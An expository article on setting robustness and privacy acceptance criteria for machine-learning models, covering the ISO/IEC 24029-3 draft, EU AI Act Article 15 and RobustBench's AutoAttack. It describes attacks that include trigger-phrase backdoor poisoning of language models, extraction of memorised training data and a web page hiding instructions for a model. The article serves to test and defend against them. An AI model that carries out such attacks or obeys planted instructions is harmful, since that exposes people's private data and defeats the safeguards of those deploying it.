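# Robustness acceptance criteria and privacy measures decided at the design stage of machine-learning models

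## Hostile inputs, memorised data and the stages of building a model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers collect data, such as labelled photographs, hospital records or text from the web, and pick a training method. The method adjusts the model's parameters (sometimes billions of them) until the outputs fit the examples. The finished model then handles new inputs, for example by categorising a photograph or continuing a piece of text.

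Letting outsiders send inputs to a model creates two risks, even if the model works well in normal use. Someone may design an input that makes it err; a model that withstands such attempts is robust. Someone may also use the outputs to find out what was in the training data, which is a privacy problem if the data concern real people. Several of the remedies change the data or the training method, so developers have to choose them before training starts. It makes sense to decide just as early what the model must withstand and to set this out as acceptance criteria. These are measurable conditions, fixed before testing, that a model must meet to be accepted.

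### Four attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. They treat predictive systems, which classify or estimate, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group they sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results or get at private information. With generative systems, an attacker may also want output that the owner has tried to block, which is called misuse. Of the attacks they describe, evasion, data poisoning, membership inference and extraction bear most directly on the choices that come before training.

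An adversarial input is any input made by someone who wants a model to err, misbehave or reveal data. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that can make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and have put black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a sign classifier. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Hostile inputs to language models are often written in ordinary language, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that the model will read for somebody else.

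Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote documents that began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these into the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

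In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part is enough to reveal the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital trains a model on such patients, and someone with a copy of one person's file runs it through the model and calculates the model's error, or loss. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the file was among them. The simplest version of the attack compares the loss with a fixed threshold. Versions that need more computation train extra models, some with the record and some without, to see what difference it makes.

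In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to output text or images from its training data, without needing a record to start from. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a separate reference model did, and checked 1,800 of them. Over 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, including one that contained a person's full name, address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number.

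### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends largely on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture, settings and any defences. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

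Developers test against an attacker with full knowledge of the model because this shows the worst case. Few real attackers know that much, but keeping the parameters secret protects a model less than one might hope. An attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, work out adversarial inputs on it, and try them on the real target, since such inputs can transfer between models. Other methods attack the target directly and typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

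Developers write these assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data (0.1 per cent in one study), which makes the attack look less practical as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share, so a threat model that gives only a percentage would not cover their attack.

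### Memorisation without overfitting

Memorisation is the storing of particular training examples in a model such that somebody can reproduce or detect them. Extraction depends on it, and it also makes membership inference easier. Memorisation is easily confused with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting is usually measured by the gap between the average errors on the two, and some researchers once used that gap to measure memorisation too. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) calls this definition dated, partly because an average cannot identify the individual examples that a model has memorised.

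A model's average loss can fail to reveal that it has memorised individual records. Suppose a model has a million training records and an average loss of 2.0 on both training and new data. If it then memorises ten of those records perfectly, their loss falls from 2.0 to zero, but the average training loss drops by only 0.00002. Comparing the average losses on training and new data would not reveal that the model now contains ten people's records.

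Overfitting is enough to make a model leak its training data, but leaks can also happen without it. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10 per cent below its test loss, which Carlini and colleagues counted as no overfitting, yet the model reproduced strings that occurred in just one training document.

Models memorise training data partly because doing so can make them more accurate. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases. If a species of bird appears in only one training photograph, storing that photograph may be the best way to identify the species in the next picture. Feldman developed the theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). As Vassilev and colleagues summarise the result, a model has to memorise some training labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will be more private.

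A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised, so a count of reproduced passages means little without a comparison with text the model never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested whether OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, would continue Wikipedia passages word for word for the next ten tokens (words or parts of words). It succeeded 7.54 per cent of the time for passages from its training data. It succeeded roughly a quarter as often for matching passages it had never seen, and those successes can only come from the text being predictable.

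An attacker cannot always extract text that a model has memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B and a set of books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model would produce it with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷, far too low to extract it by repeated prompting. Whoever writes a criterion therefore has to decide whether to limit memorisation itself or extraction within a stated number of attempts. Allowing for only one attempt is a poor choice. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations relied on single queries or on the model's most likely continuation, and cites work in which a probability-based method allowed near-complete reconstruction of certain copyrighted books.

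### Three measures and their targets

Regularisation is any change to training, such as dropout, weight decay or early stopping, that makes a model less likely to fit individual examples. Of the four attacks, it is best suited to countering membership inference and, less directly, extraction. Deep-learning models typically reach 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on their training data even when their accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80 per cent. Feldman takes this as a sign that the regularisation normally used is too weak to stop them memorising outliers and mislabelled examples.

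The term "regularisation" also covers some techniques that defend against evasion. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists three and describes the Parseval network as the most promising. It limits how far the output can move when the input changes slightly, but takes a lot of computing. If a design document promises "regularisation" without naming the technique, readers can't tell which attack it is meant to hinder.

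Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated passages from the training data to defend against extraction. Carlini and colleagues recommended it but warned that it cannot prevent every attack. In their own experiment, they extracted memorised text from GPT-2 even though OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from its training data.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data, such as a document, can change the distribution of trained models. Two parameters, epsilon and delta, measure its strength. It limits the success of membership inference and is also meant to protect against extraction of what a single unit contributed. It gives some protection against poisoning, because a planted document is also a unit of training data, but a guarantee for one document is much weaker when applied to 250. It gives no guarantee against evasion, because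 that attack doesn't change the training data. Models trained with differential privacy may be less accurate.

### From requirements to monitoring

Building a model takes roughly six stages. In the requirements stage, the developer decides what the system is for and writes the threat model and the acceptance criteria. In data preparation, the developer collects, cleans and deduplicates the data, and attackers have their first chance to poison it. Regularisation and differential privacy take effect during training. In testing, also called verification and validation, the developer checks the trained model against the acceptance criteria. Deployment gives users access to the model, which exposes it to evasion, membership inference and extraction. Monitoring lasts as long as the model is in service.

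Published schemes divide a model's life cycle into different stages. Vassilev and colleagues need only two main stages for predictive models, training and deployment, because they are classifying attacks. Brink and colleagues use a life cycle from the European standards body ETSI with six phases, which are preparation, training, operation, input, output and improvement. None of the six is for setting requirements, but in their account of the training phase, developers evaluate, change and retrain the model until it meets expectations, which someone must already have set. There is also no agreed boundary for the design stage, meaning the period before training in which developers choose requirements, data and training method. A draft international standard defines its own stages and attaches duties to them.

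The border also depends on who does the work. With generative models, one organisation often trains a general model and others adapt it. A company that adapts a model cannot deduplicate the data its supplier has already trained on. The company's design stage begins with the adaptation, and to assess earlier work it has to test the model or rely on what the supplier says.

A developer can write a robustness criterion before the model exists because the criterion describes a test. For example, a hypothetical criterion for an image classifier could require it to label at least 70 per cent of test images correctly when an attacker with full knowledge of the model can change every pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range. The 3 per cent is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows. The 70 per cent is a floor for robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs still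 classified correctly under attack. For other attacks, the measure may be the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

Test results can't be known at the design stage. A white-box attack uses the finished model's parameters to find the most damaging change to each image, and those parameters don't exist until training ends. No one can calculate the outcome from the plans either, because the widely used learning algorithms have no proofs of security. Differential privacy is a partial exception because its guarantee follows from the training procedure. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend attacking the trained model as well, since the theoretical bound describes the worst case and the actual leakage is hard to estimate.

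Fixing the criterion early also helps because some tests need preparation. To test whether a model has memorised a passage, Cooper and colleagues compare the passage's score with the scores of matching passages that were not in the training data. They insist on choosing the tolerable rate of false alarms without looking at any of those scores. With N comparison passages, the lowest rate the test can certify is 1/(N + 1), so a developer who wants 1 per cent needs at least 99 passages. The developer must either hold them back before training or find suitable text written afterwards.

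A model that passes a robustness evaluation may not pass a later one. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong when they were published; one team bypassed 13 of them by designing attacks to fit each defence. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat an evaluation as a measurement at one moment, which new attacks or further training can overturn, and they advise developers to keep testing after deployment. They say the acceptable level of risk depends on the application, and AI 100-2 recommends no figure.

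## A draft international standard that sets thresholds before tests

NIST lets the people who build and use a system decide how much risk is acceptable. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, also lets them choose, but requires them to set a threshold before they test the model and write down why they chose it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the layered models behind most current image and language systems. Companies follow such standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of test methods, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is its European edition. Part 2, from 2023, covers mathematical proof. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the draft of part 3, on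 statistical testing, in December 2025.

In June 2026 ISO still listed part 3 as under development. National bodies finished voting on the draft on 28 April, according to the Serbian institute's page (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*), but their comments can still change it before publication.

Three small words carry much of the meaning in an ISO standard. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility.

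### From inception to retirement

The draft divides a system's life into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement.

At inception, developers must document their robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them. They first name the perturbations that the system has to withstand. In the draft, a perturbation is any change to the input, hostile or not. ISO/IEC recommend starting with the domain (the range of inputs that the system is built for) and breaking it into conditions, which for a self-driving car include weather, lighting and the state of the road. Developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of each challenge. For example, "fog with visibility down to 50 metres" is specific enough to test, but "fog" alone is too vague. They must then set thresholds and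 justify them.

A developer who sets no threshold at inception must set one during design and development, taking account of a baseline evaluation of performance. That stage seems to include training, since the draft elsewhere uses the phrase "design and training", so the baseline may come from an existing model. This is the scheme's weak point for anyone who wants criteria before training. If the model loses 12 percentage points of accuracy under attack, the developer could set the limit at 15 points and be sure of passing. The only safeguard is that the developer must justify the threshold on the basis of the task, the domain, the use case and good practice, which do not include the model's existing performance.

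During design and development, developers also describe their data, including expected ranges, missing values and noise, and plan the tests accordingly. At this stage they work partly from the bottom up, using failures observed in real data. If they find a new risk, they must set a threshold for it and justify that as well.

In verification and validation, testers must check each part of the domain against its own threshold, because an overall figure can hide poor performance in one part. Suppose 95 per cent of a car's test images show daylight and the rest show night. If the model fails on 4 per cent of the daylight images and 40 per cent of the night images, the overall failure rate is only 5.8 per cent. Testers may choose how to divide the domain, but they must justify the division so that it doesn't skew the result. ISO/IEC also recommend test data that are independent of the training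 data in meaning. Neighbouring frames from one video, for example, are hardly independent even if they are separate files.

Testers must examine each perturbation separately where they can, comparing performance with and without it, and then examine "meaningful combinations". The draft has no rule for deciding which combinations are meaningful. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testers have to leave most of them out. They should choose which combinations to test before they see any results, or they could quietly drop the ones that went badly.

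When deploying a model that has already passed its tests, developers often convert it for particular hardware, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The rounding shifts the outputs slightly and may change the label of a borderline input. ISO/IEC recommend a statistical check that the converted network still meets its thresholds.

Once the system is in operation, its operators must regularly collect data that represent actual use and test the network against the same thresholds as before. How often they do this depends on the risk. If the network keeps learning, they must test it on both the old and the new data. At a re-evaluation, such as a midlife review, they must repeat the original verification and validation and document how the network and its domain have changed. ISO/IEC recommend a final assessment at retirement, which can help the developers of the replacement.

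The draft contains no rule for when a model misses a threshold, so developers have to add one themselves.

### What counts as robust behaviour

ISO/IEC define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, then define narrower types. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, such as a poor microphone for a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs outside that use, such as Austrian German. Adversarial robustness counts as in-domain because a doctored photograph of a road sign still looks like a photograph of a road sign.

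One meaning of "maintaining performance" is stability, which means that a model gives the same output when the input changes in a specified way. If f is the model, x the input and δ a permitted change, stability requires that f(x + δ) = f(x). To test a text classifier, one can swap neighbouring letters at random to imitate typing errors and count how often the label changes. A stable model can still be wrong, for example if it labels a picture of a dog "cat" both before and after the change.

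Sensitivity limits how much the output may change. For a score s, the requirement could be that s(x + δ) differs from s(x) by no more than a fixed amount. For example, if a tester adds a friendly sentence to the end of a product review, a sentiment model should not become much less confident that the review is positive.

Reachability applies to a model that acts repeatedly, such as one that steers a robot. Each action changes what the model receives next, so testers have to check whether any sequence of actions ends in a forbidden state, such as a collision. They may miss a rare path to a collision and have no good way to estimate how likely that path is. ISO/IEC therefore recommend statistical tests of reachability only where the output space has few dimensions and testers can run enough sequences.

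The draft's fourth category, relevance, concerns how strongly each part of an input influences the output. A person has to interpret the result for one input at a time, and ISO/IEC warn that generalising from such judgements amplifies the person's bias.

### Three kinds of threshold

The most familiar threshold limits how far performance may drop from normal to altered data, measured the same way on both. If accuracy falls from 94 to 88 per cent, the drop is 6 points, and a model with a limit of 8 points passes. Used alone, this threshold can favour a poor model, because a fall from 60 to 58 per cent is a drop of only 2 points. The criterion should therefore also set a minimum accuracy on altered data.

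ISO/IEC describe the drop as the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain performance, but they give adversarial testing as an example of the method even though they class adversarial robustness as in-domain. For attacks, the sensible comparison is between performance on ordinary inputs and on the same inputs after the attack.

A second threshold limits the failure rate, the share of test cases that fail a given robustness test. Many such tests only compare the outputs before and after a change, so testers don't need to know the correct answers. That makes the tests easy to run in large numbers, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass them. For attacks, it is safer to count every wrong answer as a failure.

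The last kind limits the probability that the model violates a robustness property, which is useful when failures are rare. If one random change in a million makes a model err, a tester trying random changes will need about a million attempts to find a single failure. Multilevel splitting lets the tester approach failure in steps. If each of three steps has a probability of 1 in 100, their probabilities multiply to one in a million, and the tester can estimate each one with far fewer samples.

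That is good evidence of robustness to accidental changes but poor evidence of robustness to attacks. A white-box attacker calculates a harmful change instead of drawing changes at random, so it hardly matters that such a change is one in a million. The measures of model uncertainty that ISO/IEC list alongside this threshold have the same limitation. They treat consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness, but an attacker can search for an input that makes the model both confident and wrong.

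Developers must set all three kinds of threshold ahead of the assessment. Strictly speaking, this allows them to wait until after training.

### Measures for comparing models only

ISO/IEC recommend using two further families of measures only to compare models, not to assess a model in absolute terms. They give little explanation, but the reason is clear from how the measures work.

Separability measures estimate the smallest change that would alter a model's decision. Suppose the model's score for the correct label is 1.0 higher than its next-highest score. If the gap between the two scores can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 1.0 ÷ 2 = 0.5 units can flip the decision. That maximum rate is hard to find. One method measures the rate at sampled points and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the maximum. If the samples miss a steep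 spot where the rate is 5, the model is safe only up to 0.2 units, and the estimate of 0.5 dangerously overstates the safe range. The method can still help rank two models if its errors are similar for both.

Curvature measures are based on the assumption that real data lie on a fairly simple surface within the huge space of possible inputs. They describe how strongly the corresponding surface of outputs bends, and a flatter surface suggests a more robust network. Any particular limit on curvature would be hard to justify, because nobody can convert curvature into the share of inputs that an attacker could spoil. A developer can still compare curvatures when choosing between two network designs.

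### Two sentences on adversarial inputs

The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. According to the first, testers can compute the misclassification rate for inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation. If they count every test input, this rate equals 100 per cent minus the robust accuracy.

The second sentence lists ways to produce the perturbation. In the fast gradient sign method, the tester changes every pixel by the whole perturbation budget in a single step, in the direction that raises the model's loss. In projected gradient descent, the tester takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The list also includes "mechanistic interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", which ISO/IEC do not explain.

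Both sentences use "can", so the clause does not require anyone to test against attacks. Testers who do so have to decide for themselves how to measure the size of a change, how much to assume the attacker knows, how many steps the attack may take and whether to adapt it to the model's defences. A classifier might err on 30 per cent of images under the one-step attack and on 60 per cent under the longer one, and the draft would allow its developer to report either figure.

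The clause also fits only some systems and attacks. A maximum perturbation makes sense for the pixels of a photograph, but an instruction hidden in a web page has no obvious size. The clause does not cover poisoning, membership inference or extraction, so developers need separate criteria for them.

The draft's rules on test data are more useful. They allow datasets made up of pairs, each with a normal input and an altered one that differs only in the property under test, such as an image and its attacked version. At inception, developers can set aside the original images and document how they will make the attacked versions, which they must compute again for each new model.

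### From "the model shall be robust" to a criterion

No tester could decide whether a model meets the requirement "the model shall be robust". In an invented example, a bank lets people open accounts online by uploading photographs of their identity card. A model labels the card "genuine" or "altered", and a clerk examines the cards it labels altered. If the card passes, the bank posts an activation code to the applicant's registered address as a second check. The table gives a complete criterion for the model, with illustrative numbers.

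| Part of the criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Phone photographs of identity cards from two countries, taken indoors or in daylight |
| Attacker | An applicant with an altered card who wants the label "genuine", knows the model's parameters, can change every pixel by up to 2 per cent of its range and may upload three photographs. Testers run 200 steps from each of ten random starting points per photograph |
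| Metric | Share of altered cards for which the model labels at least one of the three photographs "genuine" |
| Threshold | Below 20 per cent for each country, including the margin of error. The model must also recognise at least 97 per cent of genuine cards when nobody attacks it |
| Justification | The bank expects 400 altered cards a year, its second check misses 1 in 20, and it can tolerate four fraudulent accounts |
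| Test data | For each country, 1,000 altered and 5,000 genuine cards that do not appear in the training data, set aside before training |
| Stage of testing | Verification and validation, again after any conversion to new hardware, and every three months in service with up-to-date attacks |
| Action on failure | No release. A clerk checks every card until a retrained model passes on fresh test cards |

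The threshold follows from the justification. If 20 per cent of the 400 altered cards get past the model, the second check misses one in 20 of those 80, which leaves four fraudulent accounts. The bank has been cautious in assuming that every applicant with an altered card mounts the strongest attack, but less cautious in assuming that the two checks are independent, since a skilled forger may also know how to intercept a letter.

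The threshold has two conditions because a model could beat every attack by labelling every card "altered". The margin of error helps keep the bank from passing a model by luck. With 1,000 cards, an observed rate of 17 per cent has a margin of about 2.3 points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the model passes. At 19 per cent, the rate plus the margin exceeds the threshold, so the model fails. The draft requires neither a margin of error nor a minimum number of test cases, and testers compare only the measured rate with the threshold.

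Two other steps go beyond the draft. The bank has to update its attacks, because the regular checks that ISO/IEC require in operation use data from ordinary use. Those checks would reveal a new card design or a different type of camera, but not that someone has invented a better attack. The bank should also list the combinations it will test, such as an attack on a photograph taken in poor light.

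### What a proof would add

Even if the bank's model passes, a stronger attack might still succeed, because the testers have tried only their own attack. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes three steps for trying to rule this out. The developer represents the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in mathematical form and uses a method such as a solver to check whether the function meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

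The requirement may be local or global. A local requirement concerns a single test input. For example, a network that correctly recognises a car in one photograph should still do so when someone rotates that photograph by up to 5 degrees. A proof covers every rotation within that range, but only for that photograph. A global requirement covers all possible inputs. It is easier to write when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system for preventing aircraft collisions, than when the inputs are individual pixels. For this reason, most verification is local, including the certificates supplied with some image classifiers.

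Formal methods can struggle with large networks, where inconclusive results become a problem. If the bank applies a solver to 1,000 photographs of altered cards, it might obtain a proof for 610, a counterexample for 150 and no conclusion for 240. An attacker can then succeed with between 15 and 39 per cent of the photographs, so the bank doesn't know whether the model meets a 20 per cent threshold. If it wants to use proofs, it must decide beforehand how to count the undecided cases, and the cautious choice is to count them as failures.

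A proof also guarantees only what the requirement specifies. Even if the bank proves that no change of up to 2 per cent per pixel can fool the model, a forger may still fool it with a sticker. ISO/IEC present formal and statistical methods as complementary. Statistical tests cover many more conditions, while proofs rule out any exception within the few conditions they cover.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

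The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Companies that provide these systems must design them to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the text from before the amendments of July 2026, contains no figures for these levels. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a level of robustness.

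The article deals with faults and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

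The EU AI Act places its duties concerning attacks under cybersecurity, whereas ISO/IEC treat adversarial inputs as a matter of robustness. A company that consults a robustness standard to learn how the Act deals with attacks may therefore be looking in the wrong place. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which it says scholars have neglected.

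How to measure an appropriate level is largely left to standards. Article 15 obliges the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has also asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, with separate items for robustness and cybersecurity. If the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Publication by ISO and IEC alone would not give ISO/IEC 24029-3 this effect.

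The European standards are late. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, and the German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments on it until 15 July. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft's scope repeats the article's list of attacks and includes "objective criteria". It is less clear which standard covers robustness. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a page from the Serbian institute ISS, gives accuracy and robustness as the subject of one European draft. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list of major standards on the Luxembourg authorities' Portail Qualité, gives the same number to a draft on transparency and names no European robustness standard.

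The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act, and its recitals give late standards as one reason. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives the new date as 2 August 2028. A company that starts designing a system now may have to set its thresholds before it has a European standard to follow.

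### When a robust model is not worth the cost

Many developers could reasonably object that they don't need a robust model. Robust training takes extra computing and can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If nobody is likely to attack, the developer accepts these drawbacks and gains nothing. For example, outsiders can't send pictures to a camera that sorts apples in a factory, and they would gain nothing by fooling it. In other cases an attack is likely, but a safeguard outside the model, such as a limit on attempts or a second source of information, is cheaper.

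The law allows for this argument. Article 15 requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for scaling robustness and cybersecurity measures to the risk. The draft standard also allows for it, since ISO/IEC accept organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, such as handing control to a human operator when a detector flags something unusual.

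The objection holds for the apple sorter. Its developer must identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness, and can record that no outsider has access to the camera. The developer can then leave attacks off the list of perturbations and set thresholds only for those such as dust and changing light. This one-paragraph justification might save months of work on making the model robust to attacks.

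The bank's threshold is harder to justify because it depends on the activation letter. Without the letter, the bank could let only four of the 400 altered cards past the model, a threshold of 1 per cent. If the letter stops 19 out of 20 frauds, as the bank claims, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, or 80 cards. The letter may well be cheaper than a model that is twenty times harder to fool, but the bank has to test its claim about the letter as carefully as it tests the model. If the letter actually misses one fraud in four, those 80 cards lead to 20 fraudulent accounts instead of four.

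Some safeguards don't help at all, such as the bank's clerk, who examines only the cards that the model labels "altered" and so never sees a successful attack. A second model that screens the same photographs for signs of tampering could catch one, but an attacker who knows both models can design a photograph to get past both. A developer who relies on a safeguard instead of a robust model should check that the safeguard examines the inputs that fool the model, and that the same input can't fool both.

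The claim that an attack is unlikely can also go out of date. If the factory starts selling its apple sorter as an online service, strangers can send it pictures, and the developer has to reconsider the original justification. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary correct result. Anyone who cites a clean record as the reason for not testing should be able to explain how an attack would have been detected.

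## Image classifiers attacked within a fixed perturbation budget

The ISO/IEC draft lets testers decide how to measure a change to an input, how much the attacker knows and how hard the attacker should try. For small photographs, researchers largely agree on these choices, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench ranks models by the same test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the leaderboard's rules.

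The leaderboard section with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. Developers train on 50,000 of the photographs and test on the other 10,000.

### Eight steps out of 255

A pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, so a CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change all of them, but none by more than 8. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. If δ is the list of changes and the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

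‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The symbol on the left is the L∞ norm, the size of the largest single change. The budget is about 3 per cent of the range, so a picture of a cat should still look like a cat.

Another common measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench has a separate ranking for it, with a budget of 0.5. The L2 and L∞ budgets allow different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by half its range is just within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L∞ budget. A criterion that allows "small changes" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the norm.

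Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, because the number of possible changes to one photograph has more than 3,700 digits. Testers instead attack each image and count those the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have succeeded on more images. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model completely.

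### Four attacks, one after another

Developers used to test their defences with attacks they had tuned themselves, often badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to replace these with a fixed sequence of four attacks that has no settings for the tester to choose.

The first attack in the sequence is an improved form of projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that the ISO/IEC draft lists. It takes 100 steps, each guided by the gradient (the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest). Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size, and a poorly chosen size makes the attack look weaker than it is. AutoAttack's version starts with a large step and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or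 the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

The second attack searches in the same way but uses a different loss, because the usual one can fail when a model's output scores are scaled up. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the labels stay the same, but the model's confidence rises to practically 100 per cent and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the model is as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying the scores has no effect. On CIFAR-10, the attack aims at each of the nine wrong labels in turn. One model in their experiments kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under the first attack and 0 per cent under the second.

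The third attack, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it can succeed where the other three fail because a model's gradients are misleading.

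Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The combined accuracy is lower than the accuracy under any single attack when the attacks succeed on different images. For one well-known model, the four attacks separately leave 44.75, 44.28, 44.75 and 53.10 per cent of the images correctly classified, but only 44.04 per cent survive them all. The test can be slow, and Croce and colleagues needed almost 12 hours on one graphics processor to run it on a medium-sized model.

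AutoAttack doesn't suit every design. The benchmark excludes models whose gradients are zero (for example because they round the input), models with a random component, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool. A developer who chooses them at the design stage should therefore plan to test with attacks written for that model. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and shouldn't do better than attacks that do, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

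### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a contest between two sides:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part (min), the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the data. Ordinary training also minimizes the average loss, but without an attacker changing the images.

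Training alternates between attacking the images and adjusting the model's parameters. For each training image in their CIFAR-10 experiment, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took seven attack steps of 2/255 each, never exceeding the budget. They then adjusted the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, keeping its original label. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

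If the inner search always found the true maximum and the final loss were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on the training images. But the search is approximate. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own model, which scored 45.8 per cent under their strongest attack in 2017. RobustBench now lists a version of it at 44.04 per cent.

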